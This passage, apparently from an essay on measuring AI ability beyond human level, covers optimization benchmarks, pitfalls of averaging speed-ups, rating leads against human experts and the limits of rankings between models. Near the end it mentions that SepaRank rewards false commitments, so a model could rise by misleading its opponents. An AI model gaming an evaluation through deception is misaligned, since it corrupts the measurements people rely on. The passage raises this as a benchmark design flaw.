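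For programs, a simple remedy is to run each one and reject any false commitment. This reintroduces a verifier, so it works only where answers are easy to check. For open-ended questions, someone would have to decide which commitments were false, which the game was designed to avoid.

### Scores without a ceiling

Epoch AI recommends three benchmarks for optimization tasks, where scores can keep rising past the human record. AlgoTune measures how much AI systems can speed up numerical programs, ALE-Bench tests how well they write programs for optimization problems, and PostTrainBench tests how well they improve another AI model by further training. In the caption to a chart of PostTrainBench results, Epoch AI writes that there is "no reason to stop" at the human result, which is apparently marked at 51.1%.

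Suppose a program takes 60 seconds, the fastest version written by a person takes 10, and a model's version takes 5. The model's program is twice as fast as the human record, and anyone with a computer can confirm it. An Elo rating can't support this kind of comparison without games against people. How impressive the result is depends on whether the human record is a program that experts have tuned for decades or one that somebody wrote in an afternoon.

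Twice the speed also doesn't mean twice the ability. Halving a program's running time may at first take one obvious change, while cutting the next 5% may take a new algorithm. Every program has a fastest possible version, but usually nobody knows how fast it is. If the limit in this example is 4.9 seconds, the model has almost reached it, and later models will all get nearly the same score. A benchmark that reports a percentage, such as PostTrainBench, has an obvious limit at 100%.

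One large gain can also distort an average. If a model makes one program 100 times faster and leaves nine unchanged, its average speed-up is 10.9 times. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten speed-ups and takes the tenth root, is only 1.6 times, and the median program is no faster. A builder should publish the result for each program next to the human record, so that readers can see how many records the model has beaten.

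### How far above people?

A ranking made only from contests between AI systems can't show whether the best one is better than people, or by how much. Adding people to the contests solves this problem as long as they still win sometimes. If a model wins all 40 of its contests against a group of experts, the best-fitting estimate of its rating lead is infinite. The results rule out only loss rates above about 7%, so the lead is at least 440 points. Showing a lead of 1,000 points would take about 950 wins in a row.

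Newer models can be ranked against an older model instead of against people, if the older one has played many closely matched contests against human experts. As models improve, this requires a chain of comparisons, because the newest model would beat the oldest every time and the results wouldn't show the size of the gap. If each of nine links has an independent standard error of 20 points, the standard error of the whole chain is only 60 points, because independent errors partly cancel out. But if contests between models exaggerate every gap by a quarter, as Tomic's argument suggests they might, the total gap will also be a quarter too large.

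For many purposes, a ranking is enough. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one can let them compete, and a customer choosing between two models needs only their order. Chess engines kept improving after the Kramnik match, and games between engines were enough to show it. Han and colleagues go further and argue that relative measurement is the right approach once systems exceed human ability, because examiners may not know which tasks are both hard and checkable.

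This is a good argument for using rankings to track progress, provided that winning requires the ability people care about. SepaRank rewards false commitments, so a model could climb the table by learning to mislead its opponents instead of improving at that ability. Rankings also can't replace a comparison with humans when the decision concerns people. A hospital that wants an AI system to replace one of the two radiologists who read each scan has to know how the system compares with radiologists, and its wins over other AI systems don't show that.
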